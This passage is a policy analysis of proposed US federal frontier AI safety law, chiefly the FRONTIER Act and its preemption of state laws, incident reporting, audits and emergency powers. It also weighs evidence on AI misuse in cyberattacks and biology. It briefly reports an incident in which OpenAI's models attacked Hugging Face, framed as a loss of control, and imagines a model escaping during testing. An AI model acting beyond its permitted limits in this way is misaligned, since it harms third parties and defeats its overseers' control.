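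Under the draft, CAISI could help states with voluntary practices for assessing AI systems, and state attorneys general could ask to receive incident and audit reports. But if a developer shared information with CAISI for CAISI's general research and testing, no government could use it to regulate the activity it concerned. For example, if a company told CAISI about a weakness in how it protected its model weights, California could not use that disclosure to make the company fix the weakness.

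The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and follow it. All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The draft counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even if it harms no one, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require it to do so.

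The draft's audits would also go further than Illinois's, which cover only whether a company did what it promised. Every six months, a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization, would also judge whether the promises were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is hard to apply because no accepted method exists for weighing, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of an engineered pandemic.

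Bullock also found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's precautions inadequate. CAISI could penalize the company for withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. Auditors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of willful misconduct, so the fear of losing their licenses would have to be their main reason to be strict.

#### "Specifically regulating the development"

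In return for these rules, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before deployment, including training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud and public nuisance, and their laws on activities after deployment. California could still bring a lawsuit like the one it filed against OpenAI in November.

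No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so Bullock compared it with similar ones. It is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law connected to AI development, but broader than "expressly regulates", which appears in the federal junk email law and covers only state laws that name the forbidden subject. He expects judges to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). In that case, the Court treated California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs as a command to slaughterhouses, which Congress had not let states regulate.

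By the same reasoning, a state ban on selling models that fail a safety test would be preempted if a company could pass the test only by training the model differently. Bullock thought some state laws on chatbots and children might be preempted for this reason. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), presented the draft as raising the best state safety laws to "nationwide standards".

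The draft's timing favors preemption over safety. The ban on state laws would begin on enactment, but developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years. The country could thus spend the first year with neither set of rules fully in force, and have only about two years of federal audits during three years of preemption. If Congress did not renew the law, states could presumably enforce their old laws again.

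### The FRONTIER Act

The authors then divided their draft so that each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the House Science Committee approved its share in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with four cosponsors. They had changed it considerably in seven weeks, as a comparison with the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows:

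| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator** | CAISI, outside NIST | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| **Ordinary deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Who needs a licensed auditor** | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
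| **Power to stop a model** | Court orders to enforce the rules | Also emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| **State laws displaced** | Those specifically regulating model development | New obligations on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk |
| **End of preemption** | After three years | No end date |

The emergency power responds to the main complaints about the Fable 5 order. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need written reasons and lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could challenge a final order in federal court.

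No federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been the law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Fable 5 on those grounds. It might still have argued that its real concern was foreign military intelligence, which Lutnick's letter also cited.

The bill's computing threshold would already miss some of the most capable systems, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could correct this. States might not be able to fill the gap either, because the bill's incident-reporting clause blocks new state duties for any AI model, not only frontier models.

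#### What section 9(b) blocks

Section 9(b) would prevent states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they handle catastrophic risk, submitting to outside audits of it, and reporting safety incidents. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, and set conditions on their own AI purchases. These limits remove most of the threat to child safety laws. The section is close to the narrow trade Bullock had called reasonable.

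The word "new" is ambiguous. If it means obligations that a state adopts after the federal law, the existing parts of SB 53 would survive. If it means obligations that add to the federal duties, those parts might not survive. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the second reading, since it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. A court might still give more weight to the words of the statute than to a sponsor's summary.

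### Anthropic's draft, the midterms and the November rewrite

In October, Politico published an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only after persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A weak federal law that overrode state laws would have removed the interim protection that Anthropic had defended in 2024.

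Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stronger legislation the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Some of these duties could be easier for Anthropic to meet than for a smaller rival, so the threshold at which each duty applies would matter a great deal.

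The November elections then changed who would write any federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan might pursue a new version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

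On November 19, Trahan published a summary that changed section 9(b) so that state laws would survive if they protect the public more than the federal act does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this approach "floor preemption". Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena. By early December there was no sign of either. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees. If the House and Senate do not pass it by January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

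The new majorities do not guarantee a law. Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a Trump veto would require two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans even if every Democrat voted in favor. Trump has wanted to limit state AI laws since 2025, so he may be less willing to sign a bill that leaves the stricter ones in place than to sign Obernolte's version.

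### A 48-hour rule under each version

To compare the three versions, suppose Congress has enacted one of them and a state then requires frontier developers to report any loss of control over a model to a state office within 48 hours. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a developer discovers that it has lost control of one of its models. Nobody is in danger, so the emergency deadlines do not apply.

| Federal law | If the model is still in testing before its release | If the model is already on sale |
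|---|---|---|
| **June draft** | State rule probably blocked. Federal report due in 15 days. | State rule probably valid. State report due Wednesday at 9 a.m., federal report in 15 days. |
| **Section 9(b)** | State rule blocked. Federal report due Thursday at 9 a.m. | Same |
| **Federal floor, with a 72-hour federal deadline** | State rule valid. State report due Wednesday at 9 a.m., federal report Thursday at 9 a.m. | Same |

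Under the June draft, states could regulate only what happens upon or after deployment, so the result depends on when the model escaped. This distinction makes little sense for safety, because a model that escapes from a test can do as much damage as one that escapes from a customer's computer. But state lawyers could argue that a duty to report an accident does not regulate development, so a court might uphold the whole rule.

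Section 9(b) gives a clearer answer. The state adopted its incident-reporting rule after the federal law, so the rule is new on either reading. If the state had adopted it earlier, the state could argue that the obligation was not new, and the company might need a lawsuit to find out which deadline applied.

Under a federal floor, the state's 48-hour rule survives because it is stricter than the 72-hour federal rule. The developer could meet both deadlines by sending the same report to both offices on Wednesday morning. The rules are harder to compare if the state's is stricter in one respect and more lenient in another, such as requiring reports within 48 hours but only when someone has been hurt. Trahan's final text should therefore specify whether courts compare whole laws or individual provisions.

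Section 9(b) would block the state's rule, but the state's attorney general could still opt in to receive the federal report and could sue if the developer missed the federal deadline. The report would come a day later than the state wanted, plus however long the Commerce Department took to pass it on. The greater loss would be the power to change the rule, because the state could not shorten the deadline after a bad experience or require a kind of report that Congress had not thought of.

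### The case for a single federal rule

Supporters of a ceiling want one set of rules for a product that companies sell nationwide. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored both versions, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. For incident reporting, the concern is also practical, because every additional form, with its own deadline and definitions, takes time that a developer's security staff should spend containing the model during an emergency.

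The largest cost estimate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Its chief economist calculated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expected from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, and CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. The three frontier safety laws can account for only a tiny part of any such cost.

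A ceiling may also be necessary to pass any federal law. A floor would add federal rules to the state rules companies already face, so neither the industry nor Republicans who want fewer state laws would have much reason to support it. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, argued for compromise in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. He called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and wanted a bill that could pass, even though he considered this one imperfect.

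### The case for a federal minimum

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft turned the "current floor" of state law into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Center for American Progress (2025) recommends the Clean Air Act's federal floor as a model.

The best argument for a floor is that states can correct their mistakes faster than Congress. New York's governor signed a heavily rewritten RAISE Act about three months after the original. California's agencies proposed broader incident reporting four months after the attack on Hugging Face exposed the gap in SB 53. Congress has not voted on a frontier safety bill in the six months since the June draft. States may also become more active, since Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of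 six more state governments in November. However, faster action by states does not always lead to stricter rules. California's legislators created much of the gap in SB 53 when they narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents.

ARI's argument that SB 53 would be too weak as a national standard also supports a federal floor. If Congress had made SB 53 a federal ceiling in 2025, no state could have required audits or defined incidents more broadly until Congress acted again.

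The FRONTIER Act is considerably better than SB 53 on these points. It requires outside audits, counts a loss of control as an incident even if it causes no harm, and directs the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year. An agency that used these powers well could keep a federal ceiling up to date without further action by Congress. But an administration that disliked the rules could neglect them, and states could not compensate.

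For now, the evidence favors a federal minimum standard that states can exceed. The patchwork of state laws adds little burden as long as states do not impose conflicting technical tests, and the technology and its known risks change every few months. Congress could reduce the burden further, without barring stricter state rules, by requiring every state to accept the same incident report form and still letting states set earlier deadlines.

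### Misuse before and after Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic estimated that serious misuse would become possible between August 2025 and August 2027. The evidence so far is quite different for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

#### Cyberattacks

The forecast was right about cyberattacks. In April 2026, just over a year and a half after the letter, Anthropic judged Mythos too good at finding software flaws for a general release. By autumn, criminals were using AI agents on a large scale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double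 Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

The attacks have so far caused widespread damage, but none of these accounts describes a single attack on the scale that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The British agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new type, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

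An earlier federal law also probably would not have stopped most of them. The British agency found that attackers were using cheap open models or buying resold access to other companies' models. Rules for the largest American developers could make resale harder, but they would not affect an open model that a criminal has already downloaded from a Chinese company. The delay in Congress probably mattered more for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, where a federal duty to report could have brought in government experts.

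#### Biological weapons

The best experiment in biology found little danger from the models of mid-2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core series of tasks, which is not a significant difference.

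This result fits the view that practical skill is a major barrier. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The participants were novices, so the trial did not measure how much a model would help a trained biologist. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026.

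Later assessments are more worrying, though they rely on developers' judgments rather than trials of this kind. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower risk threshold, for help with known types of chemical or biological weapon. In November it judged that the stronger Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for help with novel weapons. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

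Applying safeguards early as a precaution does not show that a model could help someone build a weapon, so the biological part of the forecast remains unconfirmed. About eight months of Anthropic's window are left.

#### What Congress could still do by August 2027

Congress could still pass a law in that time, but most of its protections would not take effect until afterward. If the FRONTIER Act became law on February 1, 2027, the Commerce Department would have until July 31 to set up a system for incident reports, and developers would have until February 2028 to publish their frameworks. The adequacy audits would start even later, because the department would first have to write rules and license auditors. For the frameworks to be required by August 2027, Congress would have had to pass the bill by August 2026, within weeks of its introduction.

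The emergency power is the main exception, since the Secretary of Commerce could use it from the first day. Section 9(b) would also take effect that day, so the bill as introduced could stop states from enforcing their disclosure and audit rules up to a year before the federal ones began. Trahan's floor might not prevent this if courts compared state laws with federal duties that had been enacted but did not yet apply, so her final text would need to keep the state rules in force until the federal ones start.
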